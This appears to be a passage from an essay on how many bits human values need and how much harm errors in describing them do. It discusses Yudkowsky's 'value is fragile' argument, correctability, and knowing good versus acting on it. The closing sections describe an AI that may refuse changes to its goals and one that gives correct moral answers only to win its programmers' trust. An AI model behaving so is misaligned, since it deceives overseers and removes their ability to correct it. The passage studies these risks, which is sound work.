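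Another commenter objected that a direction for goodness isn't a description of goodness. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number works only in a model that has already learned about trunks, tusks and Africa. The objection is correct, and the defender of the low-dimensional view largely accepted it, replying that the model's idea of goodness is in the many parameters connected to that direction. Those parameters fit within the model's 8 gigabytes, but that is a far weaker claim than the claim of ten dimensions.

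The essay proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons between pairs of options, and then much more slowly. This result would be useful to developers because it would show that a model can learn one person's preferences from a short questionnaire, but it wouldn't show how much information the model needed beforehand.

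### How much harm does an error do?

Memory estimates are relevant to how long a description of human values might be, but not to how much damage a mistake in that description would do. A four-digit PIN carries about 13 bits, and one wrong digit makes it useless, whereas an uncompressed photograph takes up millions of bits and can look fine with thousands of them wrong.

Yudkowsky has compared values to a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* replies that errors in knowledge about looking after people vary in how much harm they do. A doctor who believed that large doses of strychnine cure colds would kill patients, but most medical errors do less harm. A fault in an aeroplane's engine can be fatal, while a fault in its galley or entertainment system usually isn't.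 The essay argues that values probably have a fairly small set of essentials and a great many details that matter less.

To illustrate this, the essay imagines humans bringing back an extinct alien species. The humans can train a language model on the aliens' books, videos and internet, which include discussions of parenting. The essay gives better than even odds that people could soon raise alien children at least as well as abusive alien parents would have, even though human intuitions about the children would often be wrong. The children could also complain when something was wrong.

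Yudkowsky's writing allows that some errors in describing human values would matter more than others. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three things whose loss would do the most damage. He thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future, but he might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these few. If so, most of a description of human values covers things whose loss would be tolerable, and the difficulty lies in getting every essential part right.

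Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether people could correct a mistake. The alien children's carers listen to them and improve, but Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that pursues its goals with overwhelming power and may not accept changes to them. Some commenters on *Value is Fragile* thought his conclusion applied fully only if a single AI quickly gained such power. One compared the alternative to writing down a phone number one digit at a time, with a chance to ask for corrections. We can't tell from a memory estimate whether people will be able to correct an AI's mistakes.

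### Knowing what is good and acting on it

A system could also represent human values accurately and not act on them. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just but aren't motivated by the answers. In his account, the desire to behave ethically depends on inborn social drives, including those behind sympathy and a sense of fairness, and some people lack the usual ones. An AI without similar drives might behave well only when doing so was useful, for instance to win allies.

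This makes good answers ambiguous evidence. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that keeps giving correct moral judgments may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Doing that well would require a detailed model of what they value, so a better model of human values would make the deception harder to detect.

Even an exact count of the bits needed to describe human values would not show whether a machine will pursue them. A machine that can tell kind acts from cruel ones well enough to choose the kind ones could use the same knowledge to choose the cruel ones. The descriptions of the two goals could share a billion bits and differ in only one, which determines whether the machine seeks what people value or avoids it.
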